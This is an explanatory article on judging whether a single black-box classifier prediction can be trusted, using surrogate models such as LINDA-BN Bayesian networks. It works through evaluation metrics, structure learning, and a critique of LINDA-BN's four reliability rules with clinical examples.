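# Reliability signals from probabilistic surrogate models: when an explanation gives reason to distrust a prediction

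## Black-box predictions, surrogate models and grounds for distrust

A reliability signal is a score or rule meant to show how likely a particular prediction of a machine-learning model is to be right. Test-set accuracy measures only the share of test predictions that are right, which is little help to someone who has to act on a single prediction. The problem is worst with models whose outputs come with no usable reasons. Researchers often fit a second, simpler model to such a model and examine the simpler one for grounds to distrust the prediction.

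A program at a clinic reads a patient's record (blood glucose, body mass index, age and so on) and outputs "diabetes". The clinician can rely on that output or order another test. The program is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020) trained such a classifier on a public diabetes dataset in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*. Their neural network, with five hidden layers of twelve units each, was right 73.8% of the time. With about one output in four wrong, a clinician would want to know whether the output for this patient is one of the errors.

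Moreira and colleagues use "black box" for a predictor whose internals are either hidden from the observer or visible but beyond human understanding. The diabetes network is a black box even to the people who trained it, because they can print every weight and learn nothing from them about this patient.

A surrogate model is a simpler model that someone fits to imitate the black box. Its training labels are the black box's outputs, not the true diagnoses. A global surrogate imitates the black box everywhere, a local surrogate only near one input. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, set out the recipe that most local methods share:

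1. Generate slightly altered versions of the patient's record (perturbed copies).
2. Run each copy through the black box and record the output.
3. Optionally, give more weight to copies that lie closer to the original.
4. Fit a readable model, such as a small decision tree or a linear model, to the copies and their recorded outputs.

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the black box's. High fidelity is easier to achieve in a small neighbourhood, because a straight line can fit a short stretch of a winding boundary but not all of it. But the size of the neighbourhood also changes the explanation. When Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted linear surrogates around one point of a toy dataset, the first feature counted in favour of the class in the widest neighbourhood and against it in narrower ones.

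Fitting a surrogate requires only query access to the black box. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model built surrogates this way for 32 clinical prediction models, taking a median of 16 minutes each. Its surrogates were more faithful than an analyst's for 28 of the 32 models.

A reliability signal can also come from a method that does not imitate the black box. The method in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* computes a second risk estimate from summary statistics of the original training data, and marks a patient's prediction as unreliable when the two estimates disagree. Signals from any source usually start as numbers, which a threshold converts into verdicts. In *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues define the resulting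 detector as a function that takes an input and its prediction and returns 1 (a flag) for "probably wrong" or 0 for "probably right".

### Four properties that come apart

The prediction is *correct* if the patient has diabetes. The surrogate is *faithful* if it matches the classifier on the perturbed copies. The prediction is *stable* if the classifier gives nearly all of those copies the same class as the original. The label share is the fraction of copies that keep the original class, and when it is near one half, small changes flip the prediction about half the time. The stated probability is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency, so that 70% of the patients who get "70%" have diabetes. A predictor p is perfectly calibrated when E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that it outputs, where y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest.

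These are easy to run together, and none of them guarantees another. Here are four invented patients, each with exactly one of the properties:

| Patient | True state | Classifier's output | Label share | Copies on which the surrogate matches the classifier | Diabetes rate among all patients with that stated probability | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | diabetes | diabetes, 90% | 52% | 55% | 70% | correct |
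| B | healthy | diabetes, 90% | 52% | 98% | 70% | faithful |
| C | healthy | diabetes, 90% | 99% | 55% | 70% | stable |
| D | healthy | diabetes, 70% | 52% | 55% | 70% | calibrated |

For Patient B, the surrogate imitates the classifier almost perfectly, but the classifier is wrong, so anyone who trusts a good explanation would be misled. Agreement with the black box is nonetheless a common way to grade surrogates; the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 34 works that use it. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how much a surrogate's fidelity to a model can differ from its accuracy on real data. He trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92 (R² is the share of variation a model accounts for; 1 is perfect). Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the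 surrogate only 0.67, which is worse than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the data. The small part of the network's behavior that the surrogate missed included whatever made the network more accurate than a linear model.

Eshbaugh's second test is more worrying for reliability signals. He trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the top and bottom tenths of the income range. A linear surrogate had nearly the same fidelity in the middle of the range as in the top tenth, about 0.65. Yet the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle and more accurately in the top tenth, where the data was unfamiliar to the network.

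Patient C's record is deep inside a region that the classifier gets wrong, so small changes to it never reach the boundary. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), models trained on a retinal imaging task had accuracy far below their average consistency under small changes, so many of their wrong predictions were also stable.

Calibration means that predicted probabilities match outcome frequencies over groups of cases, and those groups depend on the predictor. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that one calibrated forecaster can give a 60% chance of rain on a day for which another gives 30%, since each averages over a different set of days. A forecaster that always gives the long-run frequency of rain is also calibrated, but its forecasts can't distinguish one day from another. *Is This Predictor More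 Informative than Another?* (2025) compares it with a forecaster that is slightly miscalibrated around 50% but otherwise gives 100% almost every time it rains and 0% almost every time it stays dry. The miscalibrated forecaster is more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

The clinician can measure fidelity and stability immediately and check calibration against past records, but can find out whether the prediction was correct only later, if at all. Using a reliability signal therefore means assuming that something measurable now is associated with correctness, and only a count of actual errors can test that assumption.

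### Bayesian networks

A surrogate can be a linear model, a decision tree, a set of rules or a Bayesian network, which represents probabilities directly. LINDA-BN, the method of Moreira and colleagues, fits a Bayesian network around each prediction.

A Bayesian network has two parts. One is a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are variables. The other is a table for each variable, listing its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). Take three variables: family history (F), obesity (O) and diabetes (D), with the arrows F → D ← O. The joint distribution then factorises into the tables:

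P(F, O, D) = P(F) × P(O) × P(D | F, O)

With more variables, the joint probability is still a product with one factor, P(variable | its parents), for each variable. As an invented example, suppose 20% of patients have a family history of diabetes and 40% are obese. Diabetes affects 2% of those with neither, 30% of those with family history alone, 20% of those with obesity alone and 40% of those with both. The chance that a patient has all three is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032. Adding the probabilities of the four combinations that include diabetes gives an overall rate of 0.1416.

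Here diabetes is a *common effect* of two causes, obesity and family history. Until the clinician knows whether the patient has diabetes, the causes are independent, so an obese patient has the same 20% chance of a family history as anyone else. Once she learns that the patient has diabetes, the chance of a family history rises to 0.068 / 0.1416, or 48%. If she then learns that the patient is obese, it falls to 0.032 / 0.096, or 33%, because obesity already partly explains the diabetes. The standard name for this is *explaining away* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021, *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning*).

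A *common cause* behaves the opposite way. In an example from Kitson and colleagues, lung cancer leads to both a cloudy X-ray and breathlessness. While the cancer status is unknown, a cloudy X-ray makes breathlessness more likely. Once it is known, the X-ray adds no information, because the chance of breathlessness is 0.9 with cancer and 0.05 without, whatever the X-ray shows. The same pattern appears in a chain such as smoking → cancer → X-ray, where knowing whether the patient smokes does not help predict the X-ray once the cancer status is known. Observational data therefore cannot distinguish a chain from a common cause, though they can distinguish either from a common effect, so the direction of a learned arrow does not necessarily show which variable causes the other. Learning programs also cannot try every possible graph, since three variables allow 25 directed acyclic graphs and eight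 allow about 787 billion.

The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once their values are known, the rest of the network is irrelevant to predicting the variable. In F → D ← O, the blanket of family history contains diabetes, its child, and obesity, the child's other parent. As Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, the other parents belong in the blanket because they can explain the variable away. Obesity does this to family history in the drop from 48% to 33%, even though the two causes start out independent.

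Kyrimi and colleagues used a Bayesian network as the clinical model itself, predicting a clotting disorder in trauma patients. When a Bayesian network is used as a surrogate, its probability tables instead record how the classifier's output varies over the perturbed copies. A surrogate probability of 0.97 for diabetes means, roughly, that the classifier outputs "diabetes" for 97% of the copies, not that 97% of such patients have diabetes.

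### Scoring a signal

Suppose the diabetes classifier makes 100 predictions, of which 26 are wrong, close to its real error rate. A signal flags 20 of them. The counts below are invented:

| | Prediction wrong | Prediction right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, here 12 of 20, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of wrong predictions that are flagged, here 12 of 26, or 46%. Precision is informative only relative to the *base error rate*, the 26% of all predictions that are wrong. Random flags would hit errors 26% of the time, so these flags hit errors at 2.3 times the chance rate. Of the unflagged predictions, 82.5% are correct (the *negative predictive value*), compared with 74% of all predictions. The *specificity*, the share of correct predictions left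 unflagged, is 66 of 74, or 89%.

Moreira and colleagues also trained a more accurate network on breast cancer data, with 98.4% accuracy. If the signal kept its 46% recall and 89% specificity on this network, its precision would fall to about 6%. That is still four times the base error rate of 1.6%, so the flags are informative, but a clinician would have to check about 15 flagged predictions to find each error.

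The most common summary score hides this drop. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Since AUROC only compares wrong predictions with right ones, the base error rate drops out. For the flags above it is 68% with either classifier, counting ties as half. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, object that AUROC leaves out precision and negative predictive value. They prefer a score computed from the four cells of the table. Counting a flagged error as a true positive (TP), a false alarm as a false positive (FP), a missed error as a false negative (FN) and an unflagged right prediction as a true negative (TN), it is

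MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance level, and is high only when precision, recall, specificity and negative predictive value are all high. The flags in the table score 0.39, and the same signal scores 0.14 on the breast cancer classifier.

AUROC also does not determine the threshold needed to flag predictions. Johnsen and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the Matthews correlation on data kept separate from the classifier's training set. On a digit-recognition network with 97% accuracy, their detector flagged 2.6% of the test images and reached a Matthews correlation of 0.48.

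An accuracy-rejection curve shows accuracy at every rejection threshold. Predictions are ranked by reliability and removed one at a time, starting with the least reliable, and the curve plots the accuracy of those that remain. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed it for medicine, where declining to classify a patient can be safer than guessing. In the example, removing the 20 flagged cases raises accuracy from 74% to 82.5%. The curves of two classifiers can cross. In one of the paper's simulations, a support vector machine was more accurate than a random forest with no rejection, 87% to 85%, but less accurate when each rejected half the cases.

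Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, reduce the curve to the area under it (AU-ARC), which is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. Most of this value comes from the classifier. With 26 errors in 100 predictions, rejecting in random order gives an average of 0.74, and rejecting every error first gives only 0.96. With the breast cancer classifier, random order already gives 0.984. AU-ARC can therefore rank signals for one classifier on one test set, but comparing values across classifiers or test sets is misleading.

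AU-ARC also weights errors oddly. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises the mirror-image measure, the area under the curve of error against the share of cases kept, for putting excessive weight on confident mistakes, and AU-ARC has the same flaw. Among 100 predictions, an error that the signal ranks as the most reliable lowers the area by about 0.052, compared with 0.0001 for an error removed first. Scores of this family also don't measure how much harm an error does, so a missed case of diabetes counts the same as a needless second test. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same error rate at every cut-off, and so the same area, while the mistakes of one do more harm.

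The standard baseline for all these scores is the maximum class probability, which is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established it by testing networks on images, text and speech. The probability is misleading if taken at face value, since their digit classifier assigned an average of 86% to its wrong answers and 91% to random noise. But it ranks predictions well, because right answers tend to get even higher values. The AUROC for detecting errors was 97% on digits, 87% on a harder 100-class image set, and 82% on film reviews.

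Where the black box reports probabilities, this baseline requires no extra computation, so a surrogate is worth using only if it beats the baseline or adds information to it. Neither is guaranteed. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* argues that on clean data stability should add nothing to the probabilities the classifier reports, though it did add information on adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to fool the model. Some black boxes return only a class label, so the clinician has no maximum class probability to read, and a signal built from queries has a much weaker baseline to beat.

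## How a Bayesian network is built around one prediction

LINDA-BN (Local Interpretation-Driven Abstract Bayesian Network) follows the usual recipe for local surrogates, with a Bayesian network as the readable model. Moreira and colleagues described it in their 2020 preprint, and Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2021) published the journal version, *LINDA-BN*, in *Decision Support Systems*. The method needs one patient's record and query access to the classifier:

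1. Make 300 perturbed copies of the record. In each copy, every feature xᵢ gets a new value, drawn uniformly between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Features run from 0 to 1 after scaling, and the default ε is 0.1.
2. Run each copy through the classifier and record the class.
3. Cut each feature into four bins at its quartiles, so that each bin holds about 75 copies.
4. Learn a graph from the resulting table with a greedy search.
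5. Compute each variable's marginal, which is its probability distribution when the values of the other variables are unknown.
6. Return the whole network if it has at most ten nodes, and otherwise only the Markov blanket of the class variable.

The diabetes data has eight features, so the network has nine nodes, including the class, and the clinician sees all of it. The breast cancer data has 30 features, so she sees only the Markov blanket.

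Moreira and colleagues expect the label share to be near 1 for records well inside a decision region and lower for records near a boundary. They then use four rules, based on both the class marginal and the graph, to sort predictions into reliable and doubtful ones.

### The perturbed copies

In the diabetes data, age ranges from 21 to 81 and the number of pregnancies from 0 to 17. With an ε of 0.1, a copy can therefore differ from the original patient by up to six years and 1.7 pregnancies in either direction. The published algorithm doesn't rule out negative values, so a copy of a woman who has never been pregnant could have −1 pregnancies.

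Even when each value is possible, the combination may not be, because LINDA-BN varies the features independently. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which methods that shuffle a feature's values across a whole dataset can produce retired children. LINDA-BN's copies stay much closer to a real record. But if two features are strongly correlated, real records lie in a narrow band, while independent draws fill a square that extends past the band on both sides. Outside the band the classifier has to extrapolate, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that random forests are poor at reproducing the true relationship there. A low label share is a false alarm if the only copies that change class are ones no real patient could resemble.

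It is unclear how often this happens with small perturbations. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, replaced features with their average values and found that classifiers' probabilities generally became less calibrated as more features were replaced. LINDA-BN changes every feature but only slightly, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size. Their remedy, which recalibrates the classifier separately for each level of perturbation, would not help LINDA-BN because it leaves the top class unchanged, and LINDA-BN records only the top class.

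A more direct remedy is to draw realistic copies. Borgonovo and colleagues transform each feature to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, and reverse the transformation. If a Gaussian copula (a standard model of correlation) describes the features, the new points provably follow the same distribution as the real data. The method requires a dataset, which someone with only query access to the model may not have.

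Realistic copies would also make the graph harder to interpret, because an arrow between glucose and body mass index might only reflect the fact that heavier patients tend to have higher glucose. LINDA-BN draws each feature independently, so any dependence in the table beyond chance comes from the classifier. The drawback is that an arrow between two features in its graph is no evidence of how those features are related in patients.

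*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) calls the synthetic neighbourhood an inherent limitation of local surrogates, but says that such methods can serve a different aim, describing the classifier over the whole input space. That aim may be right for debugging a classifier, but a clinician deciding about one patient has more use for knowing how the classifier behaves on realistic patients.

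### The quartiles

In an invented example, the classifier labels a patient "diabetes". It gives 276 of her 300 copies the same label and the other 24 the label "healthy". The label switches to "healthy" whenever scaled glucose falls by more than 0.084, so all 24 healthy copies lie in the lowest glucose bin, where the probability of "diabetes" is 51/75, or 0.68.

This 0.68 comes from a sharp threshold in the classifier about a third of the way into the bin, although it looks like uncertainty. A bin in which the label varied haphazardly could have the same 0.68, and the quartiles are too coarse to distinguish the two cases.

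The patient's own value also lies close to the edge between the second and third bins, because the copies are spread evenly around it and that edge is their median. Which of the two bins she falls into is therefore largely a matter of chance. The network can describe her neighbourhood, but a clinician who wants to look up the patient herself cannot be sure which row to read.

Other methods make similar compromises. LIME, a widely used local surrogate method that fits a weighted linear model to the copies, also uses four bins by default, split at the quartiles of the training data. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), this binning loses the obvious link between the explanation and the black box's gradient, or how steeply its output changes near the input.

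### The graph

To compare graphs, LINDA-BN uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), in a form that Moreira and colleagues take from Scutari, Vitolo and Tucker (2018), in *Learning Bayesian Networks from Big Data with Greedy Search*:

BIC = Σᵢ [ log P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ) − (log n / 2) × |Θᵢ| ]

The sum runs over the variables, n is the number of copies (here 300), and |Θᵢ| is the number of free parameters in the probability table of Xᵢ. The first term is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the tables fit the copies. An extra parent can never make the fit worse, so this term alone would lead to arrows between almost every pair of variables. The second term subtracts a penalty of log(300)/2, or 2.85, for each free parameter.

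For the invented patient, the log-likelihood of the class column is −83.6 without parents and −47.0 with glucose as its parent, a gain of 36.6. The table grows from one free parameter to four, which lowers the score by 8.6. Overall, the score rises by 28.1, so the algorithm adds the arrow from glucose to the class.

If the 24 healthy copies were instead spread over the four glucose bins as 10, 6, 5 and 3, the gain in fit would be only 2.3 and the arrow would be left out, even though the lowest bin has more than three times as many healthy copies as the highest. Moreira and colleagues write that a variable outside the Markov blanket is "completely irrelevant to the classification". This is true of the finished network once the blanket's values are known, but the classifier may still use the variable, either because the dependence was too weak to detect with 300 copies or because the feature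 matters only over distances larger than ε.

The search is greedy hill climbing, which, as Scutari and colleagues describe it, usually starts from a graph without arrows. In each round the program scores every graph it can reach by adding, deleting or reversing one arrow without creating a cycle, and moves to the best. It stops when no single change improves the score. Since the program scores only a tiny fraction of the possible graphs, it may stop at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

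Often several graphs are equally good. Glucose → class and class → glucose have the same BIC because they describe the same joint distribution. Kitson and Constantinou (2022), in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, point out that the direction of the first arrow is therefore always arbitrary, and that the order of the columns in the data file determines it. They ran hill climbing on data from 16 networks with known structure and scored the learned graphs from 0 to 1 for agreement with the true ones. Going from the worst column order to the best raised the score by 0.412 on average, while a hundredfold increase in sample size raised it by only 0.161. With samples of 10 to 1,000 rows, a range that includes LINDA-BN's 300, column order changed the score by 0.166. The fit to the data varied much less, so reordering the columns can change the arrows while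 hardly changing the probabilities.

A wrong arrow can also lead to others. *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2025) describes hill climbing on a textbook lung-disease network. The algorithm got the direction of its second arrow wrong, and as a result later added an arrow from lung cancer to tuberculosis that should not exist. Kitson and Constantinou's fix derives the order of the variables from the data instead of from the order of the columns. That would make LINDA-BN's graph reproducible for a given set of copies, though a fresh draw of 300 copies could still produce a different graph.

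For perturbed copies, the right arrow directions are known in advance. The program draws the features independently and the classifier computes the label from them, so the true graph has arrows only from features into the class. But the penalty for large tables lowers this graph's score. Suppose the 24 healthy copies are exactly those in the lowest bin for both glucose and body mass index. A graph with arrows from both features into the class fits the class column perfectly, but its class table needs 16 rows, and it scores 40.9 above the empty graph. The chain glucose → class → body mass index needs only small tables and scores 56.1 above the empty graph. The search would end at this chain or an equivalent graph, which would not show that the label changes only when both features are low.

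Each further parent quadruples the size of the class table. With four parents, the table would have 256 rows and a penalty 727 higher than for a class with no parents. The fit of a two-class label over 300 copies can improve by at most 208, so with the default settings the class can never have more than three parents. Yet Moreira and colleagues show a breast cancer example in which the class has six parents. The software behind that example probably used another score or coarser bins.

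### The class marginal

If the class has no parents, its table contains a single proportion, 276/300, and the marginal is 0.92. This is exactly the label share.

An arrow from glucose does not change the marginal probability of "diabetes". A quarter of the copies are in the lowest glucose bin, where the probability of "diabetes" is 0.68, and the rest are in bins where it is 1. Weighting each bin's probability by the fraction of copies in it gives the overall share of copies predicted as "diabetes", which is 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.92.

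The two numbers can differ when the class has two parents that the network treats as independent. Suppose again that the healthy copies are those in the lowest bin for both glucose and body mass index, and that the graph has arrows from both features to the class. The network gives that combination a probability of ¼ × ¼ = 1/16, or about 19 copies in 300. By chance the sample contained 24, so the class marginal is 0.94 instead of the sample's 0.92. The network's figure is arguably the better estimate, since the copies' features are independent, but drawing more copies would correct the count just as well. Software that adds small artificial counts to avoid zeros in the tables would cause another slight difference.

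The central number in LINDA-BN can be found by counting labels after the second step, without building a network. LIME is similar in one case. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) notes that with a single bin per feature, LIME's surrogate is the mean of the black box's outputs. The graph adds the pattern of dependence, meaning which features are associated with a change of label and in what combinations. This pattern is also the part most sensitive to the binning and the search.

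The label share estimated from n copies has a sampling error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share. With 300 copies, the error is about 0.016 when p is 0.92, so repeated runs for the same patient would mostly give values between 0.89 and 0.95. When p is one half, the error is about 0.03, and two runs can easily give different majority classes. Using 1,200 copies would halve the error but would take 900 more queries. Even when all 300 copies get the same label, the true share with a different label could be as high as 1%.

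### The choice of ε

Using more copies doesn't help with choosing ε, which determines what the label share measures. Take the patient whose glucose value is 0.084 above the threshold. With the same classifier, her label share is 100% for any ε below 0.084, but it falls to 92% at 0.1, 71% at 0.2 and 58% at 0.5, ignoring the limits of the feature's range.

Moreira and colleagues varied ε from 0 to 1 on both datasets. On the diabetes data with a small ε, 92% of patients fell into the high-confidence category, because few copies reached a boundary. This share dropped quickly as ε grew. When ε reached half the feature range, the network's confidence had dropped in almost 90% of cases, and almost 80% of patients were in the category for uncertain predictions.

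The 92% needs careful interpretation because the high-confidence category is supposed to require arrows from features into the class as well as a marginal near 1. When ε is very small, most patients' copies will all have the same label. The class column then has no variation for a parent to explain, so no arrow into the class can improve the fit. Kitson and Constantinou mention that the algorithms in their 2022 comparison do not support columns with only one value. Any arrows in these cases probably reflect how the software handles ties rather than how the classifier behaves.

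On the breast cancer data, a larger ε mostly produced contradictions, in which the classifier gave most copies the opposite class. Moreira and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's accuracy, which places most patients in well-defined regions. Overlap between wide neighbourhoods may be another reason. If one class covers most of the space that the copies reach, predictions for patients of the other class will be contradicted however clear their own records are. The 30 features also move independently, so much of that space may contain no real tumours.

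They settled on an ε of 0.1 because it left most networks confident while still flagging possible errors. They chose it after seeing results for the test patients as well as the training patients, so the results at 0.1 may somewhat overstate how well the method detects errors on these two datasets. A user with different data has no rule for choosing ε. The same 0.1 can also be a trivial change in one feature and a large one in another, because the scaling depends on the most extreme patients in the dataset.

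## The four reliability rules read from the network

From the finished network, a clinician can read the marginal probability of the predicted class, which is close to the label share, and the arrows between the class and the features. Moreira and colleagues describe four patterns in this information and give advice for each.

Rule 1, "high confidence", applies when the probability of the predicted class is close to 1 and the class is a common effect in the graph, with arrows running into it from the features. The clinician can then trust the prediction and take the Markov blanket as the set of most relevant features. Moreira and colleagues reason that when nearly all copies get the same class, the patient lies in a well-defined decision region. They compare the common-effect graph to a linear regression, in which each feature acts on the outcome directly.

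Rule 2, "unreliable predictions", applies when the class is independent of every feature, so no arrow connects it to anything. Moreira and colleagues argue that, in a realistic decision, learning a patient's glucose should change the probability of diabetes. If no feature changes that probability, they infer that the classifier has generalised poorly and that the classification "is incorrect". In their closing summary, they say only that the pattern suggests an error.

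Rule 3, the "contrast effect", applies when the network favours the class opposite to the one the classifier predicted. The proposed explanation is that the patient lies very close to a complicated boundary and most of her copies fall on the other side. The prediction may be right or wrong, so the clinician should examine the Markov blanket and judge whether its relationships justify the class. The closing summary again differs from the rule, this time because it is harsher and takes the pattern to suggest an error.

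Rule 4, "uncertainty", applies when the network agrees with the classifier but gives the predicted class a probability much less than 1. In Moreira and colleagues' example, the prediction is "as good as flipping a coin". The advice is the same as for a contrast effect.

The rules give the probability conditions as "≈ 1" and "<< 1", without numbers. With two classes, a probability that still favours the predicted class can't be below 0.5, so "<< 1" must mean a value between 0.5 and whatever counts as near 1. The invented patient with a label share of 92% could meet either condition. In the published results for an ε of 0.1, every patient falls under rule 1, 3 or 4, so the software must have used a cutoff, but the paper doesn't state it.

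### Label share and distance to the boundary

The rules assume that the label share shows how far a patient is from the decision boundary. In the simplest case this is exactly true. Suppose the classifier uses one feature and switches class at a threshold, and a patient lies at a distance d from the threshold, where d is less than ε. Her copies spread evenly over an interval of length 2ε. All the copies that move away from the threshold keep her class, which accounts for a length of ε. Of those that move towards it, only the ones within the first stretch of length d do. The label share is therefore

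(ε + d) / (2ε)

With d = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the label share is 0.12/0.2, or 60%, and the patient falls under rule 4. Conversely, a label share of s puts the threshold at a distance of ε(2s − 1). With 300 copies, a share of 60% has a sampling error of about 2.8 percentage points, so the estimated distance is 0.020 ± 0.006.

The missing cut-offs matter more than the sampling error. If "near 1" means at least 80%, patients as close as 0.06 to the threshold get the high-confidence verdict, but if it means at least 95%, they have to be at least 0.09 away. For an age threshold in the diabetes data, these distances are 3.6 and 5.4 years.

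Most boundaries depend on several features at once. If the boundary is straight, only movement perpendicular to it matters, and the copies' movement in any direction has the same standard deviation, ε/√3, or 0.058 at the default. When many features contribute about equally, the label share is roughly Φ(√3 d/ε), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With eight features, as in the diabetes data, this changes the picture only moderately:

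| Distance from patient to a straight boundary | Label share if one feature matters | Label share if eight features matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 80% |
| 0.08 | 90% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 96% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 99.6% |

The shares in the last two rows are lower for eight features because small changes can add up. If only one feature matters, no copy gets more than 0.1 closer to the boundary, but with eight equally weighted features a copy can get 0.28 closer.

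Once the boundary can have any shape, a high label share no longer shows that the boundary is far away. A thin sliver of the other class could run right beside the patient and contain only 1% of her copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a weaker guarantee for a different kind of noise, Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. It replaces a classifier's prediction with the majority vote over noisy copies of the input. For any two-class classifier, if the true share of the winning class is p and the noise has standard deviation σ, the vote stays the same for every input within σΦ⁻¹(p) of the original. For a share of 92% and a σ of 0.058, that distance is 0.081.

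This theorem covers the vote, not the original prediction, and it does not apply directly to LINDA-BN's uniform draws. Its proof still shows that, among all classifiers with the same label share, the one whose vote flips soonest has a straight boundary at right angles to the direction of the shift.

The same work gives a limit on how close to 1 a share can be shown to be. If all n copies agree, the best lower bound on the true share, with confidence 1 − α, is α^(1/n). With the default 300 copies and 99.9% confidence, this is 97.7%, so the bound can never reach a cut-off of 99%.

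### When most copies get the other class

With two classes and a straight boundary, the contrast effect should not occur. For every copy, there is an equally likely one that differs from the patient by the same amount in the opposite direction. If one of the pair crosses the boundary, the other moves away from it, so at least one keeps the patient's class. The label share therefore can't fall below one half. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that a linear classifier and its majority vote always agree under Gaussian noise. The pairing argument extends this result to uniform draws because they are also symmetric.

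The argument also holds for a curved boundary if the other class occupies a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. At most one copy in each pair can then lie in that region, because the patient is exactly halfway between the copies and would have to lie there too if both did. So the label share can fall below one half only if the other class's region is not convex, for instance because it wraps around the patient's own region.

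Even a simple classifier can produce that shape. For example, an invented classifier might output "healthy" only when glucose and body mass index are both below their thresholds. If a patient is 0.02 below each threshold, 60% of her copies keep a low glucose and 60% keep a low body mass index, but only 36% keep both. The classifier labels the other 64% "diabetes", so the network contradicts the prediction. If the classifier required eight features to be below their thresholds, a patient who was 0.08 below each one would have a label share of 0.9⁸, or 43%. With a single threshold, the same distance would give 90%. A contrast effect therefore shows that the boundary surrounds a patient on enough sides, not that she is very close to it.

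The patient may also lie in a small pocket. If a classifier outputs "diabetes" only for scaled glucose values between 0.48 and 0.54, a patient at 0.50 has a label share of 30%. The pocket could be an artefact of a few odd training records, in which case the contradiction is a useful warning. But the network would be the same if the pocket were a real but narrow subgroup.

Two further causes are unrelated to the shape of the boundary. The first is how the program handles impossible values. For example, suppose a woman has never been pregnant and the classifier switches class between zero pregnancies and one, at a scaled value of 0.029. If the program allows negative pregnancies, 65% of her copies keep her class. If it draws only possible values, between 0 and 0.1, the share drops to 29% and her case moves from rule 4 to rule 3. The verdict becomes more severe because, without the impossible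 copies, the draws are no longer symmetric around her value.

The other cause is chance. A patient whose true label share is 52% would get a majority for the opposite class in about 23% of runs. Randomized smoothing tests whether the vote differs significantly from an even split and abstains if it does not. With 300 copies, that test requires a majority of at least 168 at the 5% level. LINDA-BN has no such test, so it treats 151 copies against the prediction as a contradiction, just as it would treat 290.

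Even a clear majority isn't necessarily a better prediction than the original. Randomized smoothing would output the majority class, but it also involves training the classifier with noise added. With enough noise, images and their noisy copies barely overlap as sets, so there is no particular reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to label noisy ones correctly. A clinician with only query access can't retrain the classifier. At the default ε, no single feature changes by more than 0.1, but a typical copy lies about 0.32 from the original record in the breast cancer data, which has 30 features, and about 0.16 in the diabetes data, which has eight. The more features there are, the more a contradiction may reflect how the classifier handles unfamiliar records.

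### The conflict between rules 1 and 2

Now take a patient far from any boundary, all of whose 300 copies get the label "diabetes". The class variable is constant, and a constant is independent of everything. For any value x of any feature X,

P(class = diabetes, X = x) = P(X = x) = 1 × P(X = x) = P(class = diabetes) × P(X = x)

which is the definition of independence. The patient meets the condition of rule 2, so her prediction is supposedly incorrect. The probability of her predicted class is also exactly 1, which is the best possible value for rule 1. This follows from the definitions alone and needs no experiment. The most stable predictions a classifier can make satisfy the condition for calling them wrong.

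Rule 1 also requires arrows into the class. Read strictly, this requirement does not separate the two rules and gives a worse result, because the unanimous patient then fails rule 1 and receives only the "unreliable" verdict.

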